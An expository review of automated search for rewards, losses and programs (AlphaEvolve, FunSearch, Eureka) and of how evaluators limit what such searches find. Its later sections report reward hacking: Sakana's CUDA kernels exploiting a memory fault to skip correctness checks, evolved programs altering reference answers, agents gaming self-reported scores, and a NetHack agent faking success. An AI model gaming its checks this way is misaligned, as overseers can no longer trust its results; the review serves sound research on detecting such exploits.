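| What kind of mathematical objective is it? | Non-convex or highly non-linear | Convex or linear |
| How can the user measure success? | A calculation, test data, a simulation or a load test, typically within minutes | Only by a person's judgement |

A problem can be a poor fit for AlphaEvolve for reasons other than gradability. A linear objective is easy to grade, but exact solvers already handle many such problems well. Google Cloud directs users working with protein structures to specialised systems such as AlphaFold, because AlphaEvolve needs candidates that an ordinary program can express.

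### Does ease of checking predict what gets solved?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His conditions for easy verification are similar: people agree on what counts as success, and the checks are fast, run in parallel, track quality closely and rank solutions by how good they are. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly asks whether an AI can start a task afresh, make many attempts and receive an automatic reward.

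According to Wei, easy verification allows many training steps, each with plenty of information. A sudoku is slow to solve but quick to check. A new diet is easy to propose, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But Wei also says that a benchmark without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison.

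*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that the top models' scores had become nearly indistinguishable on 29 of them. Closed formats such as multiple choice are easier to grade than open-ended answers, but benchmarks that used them were no more likely to reach this point. A benchmark's age and number of test questions were better predictors. These results are only weak evidence against Wei, because the researchers excluded benchmarks with unclear scoring, and models can have similar scores without having solved a task.

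In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, track seven optimisation problems with clear numerical measures, including the strength of a chess program and the time needed to train an image classifier. None showed a clear acceleration by August 2026, but reports of software vulnerabilities rose sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026.

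Vulnerabilities are often easy to confirm too, so ease of checking alone can't explain this difference. METR suggests that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, or that AI companies may be keeping their own efficiency gains secret. Since August, OpenAI's AI-generated algorithm has also improved one of the seven records, lowering the matrix-multiplication exponent from about 2.371 to 2.25.

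The 67-problem study is a more direct test, because the researchers sometimes changed their advice to AlphaEvolve without changing what they measured. One problem asks for a small set of integers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. AlphaEvolve could not beat the known bound of 2.6571 on its own, but it reached 2.6390 after the researchers showed it code for a classical construction. On another problem, it improved immediately when they told it only that a better construction was possible. The hints did not change how easy each goal was to check, so the improvements came from what AlphaEvolve knew.

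Failures are harder to interpret. The "happy ending" problem is to find how many points guarantee that some k of them form a convex polygon. AlphaEvolve looked for sets of 2^(k−2) + 1 points with no such polygon, and for every k up to 8, the best set it found had exactly one. Mathematicians have proved that at least one is unavoidable for k = 4, 5 and 6, so AlphaEvolve had done as well as possible there. The same may be true for 7 and 8. Wei's law covers only solvable tasks, so it is hard to refute with unsolved problems like this one.

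A task can also be easy to check for the same reason it is easy to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that language models tend to be good at verifying answers on the tasks they solve well. On some tasks, such as factual recall, checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities have improved faster since 2024, but cautions that its measures may not reflect progress on tasks that are harder to verify.

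The evidence supports a narrower claim than Wei's. A search like AlphaEvolve's needs a goal that is easy to check, but it may still fail to reach that goal. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best on problems that needed the right combination of known ideas, and they doubt that it suits problems that need deep new insights.

### How the gradable domain grows

More goals become gradable as people build better tools for checking them. Wei notes that some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for an exam or a thorough set of tests for a program, can make a task much easier to verify.

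Formal proof checkers reduce the need for a person to check proofs. Georgiev and colleagues used another AI system, AlphaProof, to translate a proof about three-dimensional Kakeya sets into Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. This worked only because the proof was fairly elementary and Lean's library already contained the necessary steps. The four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof.

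A proof checker is repeatable and hard to fool, but it doesn't measure how close a failed proof came. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch for this reason. Other AI systems have managed without such partial credit. METR lists a 2026 counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with AI help, and by November AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Partial credit may therefore be a requirement of evolutionary search more than of AI problem-solving in general.

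Simulators loosen the requirement that tests be cheap. Google Cloud suggests guiding the search with a cheap simulation and confirming the winners with a more expensive test. The simulator's errors become part of the outer target, as happened with the robot policy that scored well in simulation but did not move forward on a real track.

Automated laboratories can make physical measurements without people, and ENPIRE has already automated this kind of physical testing for robots. But the measurements remain slow. Bäuerle and colleagues mention "self-driving" laboratories that use statistical methods to choose each experiment, so that they need as few trials as possible. A search that needs thousands of scores could not run this way unless the trials became much faster.

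*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates US occupations by how well their tasks suit reinforcement learning, using features such as verifiable rewards and environments that a computer can simulate. Microbiologists rate low, partly because they do physical laboratory work. Gas plant operators and railroad conductors rate high, because their equipment gives immediate feedback. The ratings measure exposure to automation and don't show that AI can do these jobs.

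For matters of taste, Google Cloud suggests collecting human judgements before the search starts. An expert compares pairs of candidate outputs, and a statistical model fitted to those choices becomes the evaluator. The search can then run without a person, but the model may be wrong about candidates unlike any the expert saw. Google Cloud warns against having a language model grade candidates from a rubric (a written list of criteria) during the search, because the grading takes too long, varies too much and is easy to exploit.

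AI systems can also write evaluators, which reduces the human work. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks that lack one. On four benchmarks, its verifiers agreed with the official verdicts more closely than those from seven simpler systems did. On Terminal-Bench, one of the four, the generated verifiers erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official verifiers more often accepted wrong solutions. Rejecting correct solutions is probably the safer mistake for a search, because it wastes good candidates, while accepting wrong ones gives the search something to exploit.

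## Which objectives a search can find when its evaluator is fixed

Suppose an evaluator takes little compute, is repeatable and impossible to cheat, and measures exactly what its designers intended. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) states that systems like AlphaEvolve can work only in domains that have evaluators, and that limit would remain. Another limit applies inside those domains. If a search produces a reward or loss that is better in some respect the evaluator doesn't measure, the search won't detect the improvement.

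### The argument and its premises

The argument for this limit has three premises:

1. Selection depends on a candidate only through its score.
2. Candidates with equal scores are therefore equal as far as selection is concerned.
3. The search cannot change how the score is defined.

A search therefore keeps a discovered objective because that objective serves the outer target, and it can't rank objectives by a standard that the score doesn't reflect.

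This is a short step from the premises, so the real question is whether they are true of actual systems. Eureka fits them almost literally, because F alone decides which program wins each round and which one the search returns. FunSearch leaves more to chance. It groups programs by their "signature", the list of scores they get on each test input, and picks a group i with probability

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T)

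where sᵢ is the group's overall score and T is a "temperature" that sets how strongly the draw favours high scores. Two programs with the same signature belong to the same group, however different their code is.

The first premise is not strictly true of FunSearch, which favours shorter programs within a group. Gorantala and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve's selection balances the evaluator's scores against diversity in properties such as program length and complexity. But people wrote these rules before the search began, and the search can't change them either. The premise holds if "score" means every quantity that the selection rule uses. On that reading, brevity is a small part of FunSearch's outer target.

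Selection can also depend on what a program does. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) used a language model to list the concepts in each program, then favoured parents whose concepts were more common among high-scoring programs than among low-scoring ones. On a set of combinatorics problems, their system improved faster than selection by score alone, mostly by learning which concepts to avoid. The argument still applies, because a concept gains or loses weight only through the scores of the programs that contain it.

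The third premise holds within a run but not between runs. When the mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied refined their goals after seeing early results, they were the ones applying the new standard. (Systems that rewrite their own scoring functions are a harder case.)

### A tie between two losses

An invented example shows what the argument rules out. A search has produced three losses for training a classifier. The evaluator measures only the trained model's accuracy, but the model's users also value calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Accuracy and calibration both range from 0 to 100.

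| Loss | Accuracy | Calibration | Score: accuracy only | Score: 80% accuracy, 20% calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | 80 | 74.0 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 80 | 82.0 |
| C | 82 | 30 | 82 | 71.6 |

If the evaluator measures only accuracy, C scores highest and A ties with B. The search has already found B, which many users would prefer to both of the others, but nothing in its archive shows this. If the next prompt has room for only one of the tied losses, A is as likely to be included as B. If the evaluator also gives weight to calibration, the order becomes B, A, C.

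B overtakes C once calibration counts for more than about 3% of the score. Below that, calibration acts as a tie-breaker that puts B ahead of A but leaves C first. Google Cloud recommends tie-breakers because a coarse score leaves many candidates tied and stalls the selection of parents. A user who adds one to speed up a search is also deciding which of the tied candidates is better.

Selecting losses for accuracy also affects calibration. If losses that raise accuracy usually improve calibration too, the search will improve both while measuring only accuracy. In the table, the most accurate loss is the worst calibrated, so the search makes calibration worse. Whether calibration improves or worsens depends on the candidate losses and can't be determined from accuracy scores.

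### How much the scores can tell the search

The same limit has a quantitative side. If a search collects N scores and each can take k distinguishable values, there are kᴺ possible records of scores. The record therefore carries at most

log₂(kᴺ) = N · log₂(k) bits

One run of Eureka scores up to 80 programs. If F is a success rate in whole per cent, it has 101 levels, so the scores can convey at most 80 × 6.66 bits, or about 530 bits. That is about 67 characters of plain text at eight bits per character. A working reward program needs correct syntax, the right variable names and information about how a hand opens a cabinet. Most of this has to come from the proposer, the task description, and any feedback richer than a score.

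Real searches usually get much less information than the bound allows. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that choosing one of n candidates conveys at most log₂ n bits. Choosing the best of 16 programs therefore gives at most 4 bits, and five such choices give at most 20. This rule doesn't cover systems that also report the scores themselves, as Eureka does.

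Noise lowers the number of distinguishable values. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) measured how much the accuracy of one fixed method varied on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Even after ten attempts at every question, the standard deviation was more than one percentage point, so 101 levels is an optimistic estimate for an evaluator like this. Reducing the standard deviation to half a point would take more than 60 attempts per question.

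A search can use rough scores effectively because selection needs only comparisons. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) finds that sparse evaluation can sustain improvement. In one comparison, all candidates after the first ten were tested on 60 of 300 items. Accurate estimates of each candidate's score were not enough for reliable decisions, which depended on testing candidates on shared items and giving them comparable scores.

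The bound concerns where the content of a discovery comes from. It doesn't limit how much better the result can be, as Mao and colleagues note about their own rule. If the proposer offers one useless reward and one excellent one, a single bit is enough to pick the excellent one.

### Standards that come from the proposer

One objection is that the proposer isn't neutral. A language model trained on human code and writing may have picked up standards that nobody put into the evaluator. In the example, it might have learned that good calibration matters and so write losses like B more often than losses like A. The proposer would then also be selecting objectives, before the evaluator scores any of them. Leleu and colleagues formalize this by saying that the language model restricts the search from the set X of all programs to a learned subset W of programs that it treats as plausible.

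Even when the evaluator is fixed, the choice of language model can greatly affect what a search finds. In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models on eight tasks, with the same starting candidates, evaluator and selection rule for every model on a given task. The results varied widely. The models' ability to solve a task without any search explained part of this, but models that started out nearly equal often finished far apart. When the task was to find a short tour of 60 cities, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept improving, while Mistral 7B, which had been about as good without a search, kept producing novel tours but gained little from them. The models that did best made frequent small improvements, and the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its success. These are old models, and each ran only twice per task, but the differences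 between them can't be due to the evaluator, because they all shared it.

Gideoni and colleagues went further and removed selection from most of the process. Their simplest method asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and keeps the best one. A second method runs for several generations, but shows the model a random sample of earlier programs that ran, regardless of their scores. They compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, spending $20 per problem on each method. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second method did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the exact counts mean little, but a search that uses scores only to pick the final winner can evidently be competitive.

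The task description matters in the same way. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as putting larger circles near the centre. ShinkaEvolve reached its previously published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a minimal prompt.

Selection by score helps more on some problems. Ma and colleagues compared two rounds of Eureka, which wrote 32 rewards in total, with a version that wrote all 32 as first attempts. The two-round version did better on both sets of robot tasks.

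Mao and colleagues provide the most striking case, although they trained a model's weights rather than searching over programs. They trained OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct. They also replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning. The model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% before training to 68.5% after the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The improvement must have drawn on abilities the model already had, which the instruction helped to bring out.

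So the objection is right that good qualities can enter a search even if the score doesn't measure them, but the proposer can't show that they are good. The 68.5% comes from the best of 32 runs, and the researchers needed an accuracy test to identify that run. A proposer that favours well-calibrated losses may fill the archive with them, but the search will not rank them above the others. If the proposer favours bad losses, the archive will fill with those instead.

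The proposer's standards are also weakest when they are most needed, because selection works against them whenever meeting them lowers the score. They can still break ties. Under FunSearch's formula, a group of programs that scores lower than another by an amount T is only 37% as likely to be drawn. T falls as an island fills up, so the same shortfall then reduces the group's relative chance further. A proposer can keep reintroducing a quality that lowers the score, as DrEureka's did after a request for safe behaviour, but selection does not favour that quality.

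FunSearch also shows that a proposer's bias can be valuable. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it tended to find symmetric solutions, even though these are rare. They attribute this to its bias toward short programs and to the language model's tendency to write code the way people do. The evaluator did not reward symmetry, but the researchers built the next search around it.

### Feedback that carries more than a score

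The 530-bit bound assumes that each trial returns only a score. Many systems return more. Eureka, for example, also reports on each reward component. Google Cloud advises AlphaEvolve's users to pass sub-scores back to the language model so that it can reason about trade-offs.

Text feedback can carry even more information. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, point out that standard reinforcement learning gives a language model only one bit per attempt, indicating whether it was right or wrong. They trained models to use written criticism as well, and this beat strong baselines on several benchmarks. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers an extreme case in which the feedback identifies the best action no matter what the learner tried. The learner can then act perfectly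 without working out the value of the other actions.

Feedback of this kind makes the numerical bound irrelevant, since one paragraph of criticism can contain more than 530 bits. A and B would still tie, because the extra information reaches the proposer but isn't used in selection. If the proposer received a report that loss A was badly calibrated, it might write something like B in response, but B would still score 80, the same as A.

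The source of the feedback also matters. Any person or program that can name the best action has already applied a standard for what counts as best. When a person comments on a running humanoid, the standard is that person's, and the search is no longer fully automated. When a program writes the report, its designers decided in advance what to include. Eureka's reports list reward components because Ma and colleagues thought they would be informative. A fixed reporting program lets more qualities influence a search, but the search can't add others.

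### Objectives that prove useful elsewhere

Another objection is that people often find that an objective chosen on one task works on others, as Lu and colleagues did with DiscoPOP. If the search can find objectives that are good by standards it never used, the limit may seem to have little practical effect.

Singh and colleagues distinguish between what the best reward captures and what the agent learns for itself, which helps explain why this happens. In the food-and-water experiment, each agent had to learn where the food and water were, while the best reward's penalty for thirst captured what was the same in every world. A reward like this should also work in worlds that played no part in the search, as long as they have the same features.

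An evaluator that averages over many different tasks makes this more likely, because a candidate can't score well by suiting just one of them. But if two rewards do equally well on all of those tasks and only one works on a new task, they are tied in the same way as A and B. Somebody has to try both on the new task to find out which one works. That test is a held-out evaluator, which applies a standard the search did not have. If people then use its result to choose which reward to keep, the test has become part of the selection.

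Objectives can transfer to other tasks, so a search may well produce some that are useful far beyond the tasks used to score them. But it can aim for such objectives only by scoring candidates on tasks that resemble the ones where they would be useful.

### Several scores at once

Users can give AlphaEvolve several scores instead of combining them into one. It then tracks the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on one score without doing worse on another. Such a search can discover combinations that nobody asked for or thought possible.

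Suppose accuracy and calibration are now separate scores. Loss A drops off the frontier because B is equally accurate and better calibrated, which breaks their tie without anyone having to choose a weight. B and C both stay on the frontier because each is better than the other on one score. The search might then find a fourth loss that the users might never have guessed existed, with an accuracy of 82 and a calibration of 88. This would remove C and leave B with only a slight advantage in calibration.

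This expands what the search can find. It also raises the information bound, since m scores per candidate can carry up to m times as many bits as one. But the frontier doesn't determine whether B or C is better, so the users must decide or write a rule for choosing. The new loss is also a new trade-off between two qualities that people had already listed. If it made training much slower, neither score would show it. Each added score lets the evaluator measure another quality, but people have to think of that quality first.

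### Survival as an evaluator

A broad enough evaluator might ignore very few qualities. Evolution is the usual example. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nature gives organisms no reward function, so evolution must have produced their preferences. These include hunger, curiosity, play and attachment to offspring. A search that scored artificial agents by long-run survival in a rich world might produce equally varied objectives, because almost anything an agent does can affect whether it survives.

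Evolution also weakens the idea of a fixed target. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that what makes an individual fit changes as the rest of the population evolves. The rewards individuals pursue therefore keep changing too, with no clear point at which they would settle. For instance, a reward for running fast may work well until the predators get faster. The definition of the score stays the same, so the third premise holds, but the same candidate can score high at one time and low at another. In this way, a fixed evaluator can drive an open-ended succession of new objectives.

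This is the best of the objections, because it shows that a fixed score can restrict the variety of what a search finds very little. But a broad evaluator can still leave things out. When the score is survival, nearly every kind of behaviour affects it, but curiosity and kindness count only as far as they help an agent survive. Two agents that are equally likely to survive are tied, even if one is cruel. An agent whose kindness slightly shortens its life ranks below one that is indifferent to others.

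The origin of a standard also needs explaining. Some theories explain an animal's rewards by set points, which are levels the body works to maintain, such as a normal body temperature. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that these theories leave the origin of the set points to evolution. It concludes that a formal account of goals needs a formal account of the process that produced them. For an artificial search, part of that process is the world in which the agents must survive. The designers of the search decide what food and dangers that world contains and when a life ends.

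Searching with a broad evaluator also takes a lot of computation. If the evaluator records only whether an agent survived, each life gives at most one bit, at the end of a long simulation, so 80 lives give at most 80 bits. Evolution could work with so little information per life because it had vast numbers of organisms and a very long time. Someone running a search would probably add earlier and more detailed scores, which means choosing particular qualities again.

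### Form, purpose and usefulness

The phrase "limited by the evaluator" can be read as three different claims, which makes the conclusion easy to overstate. The first is that the evaluator limits the form of objectives, so a search can find only rewards and losses that resemble the evaluator's score. The argument does not support this claim, and the evidence is against it. Singh and colleagues write that the best reward "need not bear a direct relationship to the fitness function", and some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with expert-written rewards.

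Choices other than the evaluator limit the form an objective can take. The proposer writes only programs it judges plausible, and people decide what kinds of program the search may consider. Gideoni and colleagues showed how much this human decision matters on a problem in analysis where lower values are better. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3521, the same value as AlphaEvolve. When the researchers rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. They call the existing systems "confined" because the systems couldn't alter the part of the setup that mattered most.

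An objective that a search keeps because it raises the evaluator's score can also be valuable for many other reasons. A loss selected for accuracy may turn out to be well calibrated, take little compute and help on a task that didn't exist when the search ran.

The argument does support a limit on the purposes the search selects for. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, describes reward design as choosing the agent's goals so that they serve the designer's goals. The agent may pursue novelty, avoid thirst or open boxes, even if the score measures none of these. The search keeps such a goal because agents that pursue it score well. If the score gives no credit for some other purpose, an objective that serves that purpose better can survive only by luck, because the proposer tends to suggest it, or because it also happens to score well.

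In the food-and-water experiment, some rewards prevented thirst better than the winning reward but ranked below it on fitness. Someone who wanted an agent that was rarely thirsty could have used one of those rewards unchanged, but would have needed a different F to select it.

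## When the score rises and the goal is not served

No real evaluator is as good as the one assumed in that argument. A candidate can outscore the others because it was lucky, because the evaluator doesn't measure its weaknesses, or because it benefits from a fault in the scoring code. These causes need different remedies. More testing exposes a lucky score, for example, but a fault in the code can produce the same false score every time.

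### Choosing the luckiest candidate

Suppose a search produces 100 equally good candidates, and each score is the true quality plus random noise with standard deviation s. If the noise is bell-shaped and independent, the highest score averages about 2.5s above the true quality. If each candidate answers its own random sample of 100 questions and would get half right in the long run, s is 5 percentage points and the winner scores about 62.5%. This excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.0s for 4 to 1.8s for 16 and 3.2s for 1,000.

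Testing the winner on 100 new questions brings its expected score back to 50%. The questions have to be new, because repeating the old ones preserves any advantage the winner got from the original sample. If people retest ten finalists and again pick the highest, the new score is inflated too, by about 1.5 standard errors.

When candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true quality has a standard deviation of q, the expected genuine share of its lead over the average candidate is

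q² / (q² + s²)

so half the lead is real when q equals s. Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage its offspring will inherit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply it to systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better.

In the main experiments, small Qwen models wrote four new versions of an instruction in each round, and the loop compared them on the same set of questions every time. The final score overstated accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The table shows later tests with a newer model, which started from an instruction that already worked well, and with GEPA, a published system for improving prompts. The tasks are sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers'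 queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| System | Task | Questions used for selection | Reported gain (points) | Held-out gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | TREC | 16 | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Simple loop | TREC | 256 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Simple loop | Banking77 | 16 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Simple loop | Banking77 | 256 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA | TREC | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
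| GEPA | Banking77 | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Hu and Tang also tried stricter rules for accepting a change, but these did not improve complete runs. A small final test, which scored the first and current instructions on 64 unused questions, was more useful. It used a tenth of the resources that the search did, removed the average bias in the reported gain, and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so measuring a gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

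A search can also adapt to one test set over many rounds. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from 32 of them. It worked with results from six models and received only the average prediction error. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on a seventh model, which the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

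The loss can be substantial even when a search finds good candidates. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that agents in machine-learning competitions reached the 64th percentile on average when they chose their own submission by its validation score, but would have reached the 71st with the best submission they had produced. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites a similar gap of 9 to 13 percentage points in medal rates and attributes it partly to overfitting and partly to agents gaming their self-reported scores.

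Reusing a test set doesn't always do this much damage. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) links the small gap in ordinary machine-learning research to how briefly the resulting method can be described. This fits the earlier point about information, because a short program can store little about the peculiarities of a test set.

### Goodhart's law and the theorem on safe proxies

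Retesting can't reveal a criterion that the test leaves out. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once people optimise for it. A school's exam results may reflect good teaching until the school starts teaching only what is on the exam.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy for the true reward is guaranteed to do no harm. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, not counting ties. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

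Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two cleaned. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is safe, as long as the robot simply cleans each room or doesn't. Any plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which makes up for a missed kitchen.

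The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 from both the proxy and the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner, so the proxy now ranks these two options in the opposite order from the owner.

The main theorem generalises this. If the set of possible policies includes all small adjustments to the probabilities of some policy's actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. A proxy that simply leaves something out can't be safe in this sense. The reason is that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

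J = Σ R(x, a) · V(x, a)

where R is the reward for action a in state x, and V is how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits counting less. Each reward function therefore defines one direction of steepest improvement in the space of visit frequencies. Unless two rewards point in the same direction, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies, there is always a safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also finds that when the errors are in a simulator rather than in the reward, opposite rankings are again almost unavoidable for large sets of policies, and even a finite set doesn't guarantee a safe alternative. This matters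 for any search that scores candidates in simulation.

The theorem covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It also treats every disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike, however small or unlikely. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change, yet a dishwashing reward that ranks such a policy low counts as hackable. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee but doesn't predict that a given search will go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, in which reward hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under an ordinary starting policy.

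### How true quality changes as the proxy score rises

Experiments can show when the harm begins. In a standard design from a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model replaces human raters, and a smaller proxy model is trained on labels from the gold model. Researchers then optimise answers for the proxy's score and check them with the gold model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that gold reward typically rises at first with the square root of K, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original, then stalls or falls beyond some point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for DPO and for methods that only choose among finished answers. Choosing the best of N answers is the closest of these methods to program search, and its K is ln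 N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.6 for N = 100.

The fall in true quality suggests that the highest-scoring candidates share some weakness. Chance alone doesn't explain it, because with bell-shaped noise, choosing from more candidates still raises the winner's expected true quality, though by less than its score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which a team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard on a score for positive sentiment, and the model steered every story towards a wedding party.

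Aouad and colleagues measured how much better data for the proxy would help. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters, then selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward each proxy could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99% of the variation, and a straight line explained 57%. Their theory gives an upper bound of the same form:

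gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the bound. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. Because a model supplied the "true" reward, these curves measure how far two models diverge, and a comparison with human judgement could look different.

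### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

Faults in scoring code can produce much larger errors. On February 20, 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system translates operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into Nvidia's CUDA language and then evolves the kernels for speed. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernels that passed.

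Sakana reported that 186 of 250 tasks ran at least as fast as in PyTorch, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those 186. On its launch page, it reported much larger speedups for particular operations, up to 381 times for one and 147 times for another.

Outside developers tried the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels and could not confirm the claimed speedups. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reproduces the company's apology, which says the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark Sakana used, describes a common fault of this kind, in which a kernel does no work but the checker reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer. Such a kernel can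 score higher on speed than any that does the calculation.

Sakana had already caught one such trick before the launch. According to Halfacree, it discarded some early results because kernels had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. The team fixed that fault but evidently missed the other one.

The company strengthened its tests and withdrew the original claims. Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report quotes chief executive David Ha as saying the real improvement would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level".

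In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran an updated system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks and found an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

These remaining faults were in the tasks. Some tasks had outputs so small that a wrong answer fell within the permitted error, and others had outputs that barely changed with the input. The new benchmark, *robust-kbench*, tests each kernel with several inputs and starting values and measures its speed in more than one way. The system still produced kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's on this benchmark.

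The old archive of about 30,000 kernels remained in use. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared its results with Sakana's on 59 problems, but reviewers first had to reject any kernel that gamed the task and move on to the next fastest.

### Other cases in program search

FunSearch's developers met similar problems. One of them, Alexander Novikov, told Dharna and colleagues that evolved programs had changed their own input data or returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected real ones. One approach was to find the reference answer in the computer's memory and alter it to make the task easier. Novikov thinks that searches over code are especially prone to this when the evaluator runs the code, because the code can then interfere with the system that scores it.

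*hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes GSO, a benchmark in which models try to speed up real software. Its developers found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests.

A program that exploits the evaluator can do more damage in an evolutionary search than in a single attempt. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a candidate with an inflated score may become the parent of most later candidates. Its system, Vesper, therefore has a second agent inspect each candidate that passes, and prevents suspected hacks from becoming parents.

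### Do better proposers make the divergence worse?

A better proposer can find scoring faults that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the computer game NetHack that had to find a character called the Oracle deep in a dungeon. It trained on rewards distilled from a language model's judgements of progress and succeeded 40% of the time, far more than researchers expected. But the agent was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters look like other characters. When one looked like the Oracle, the scoring code recorded a success. Earlier algorithms had not found this fault. The researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more thoroughly.

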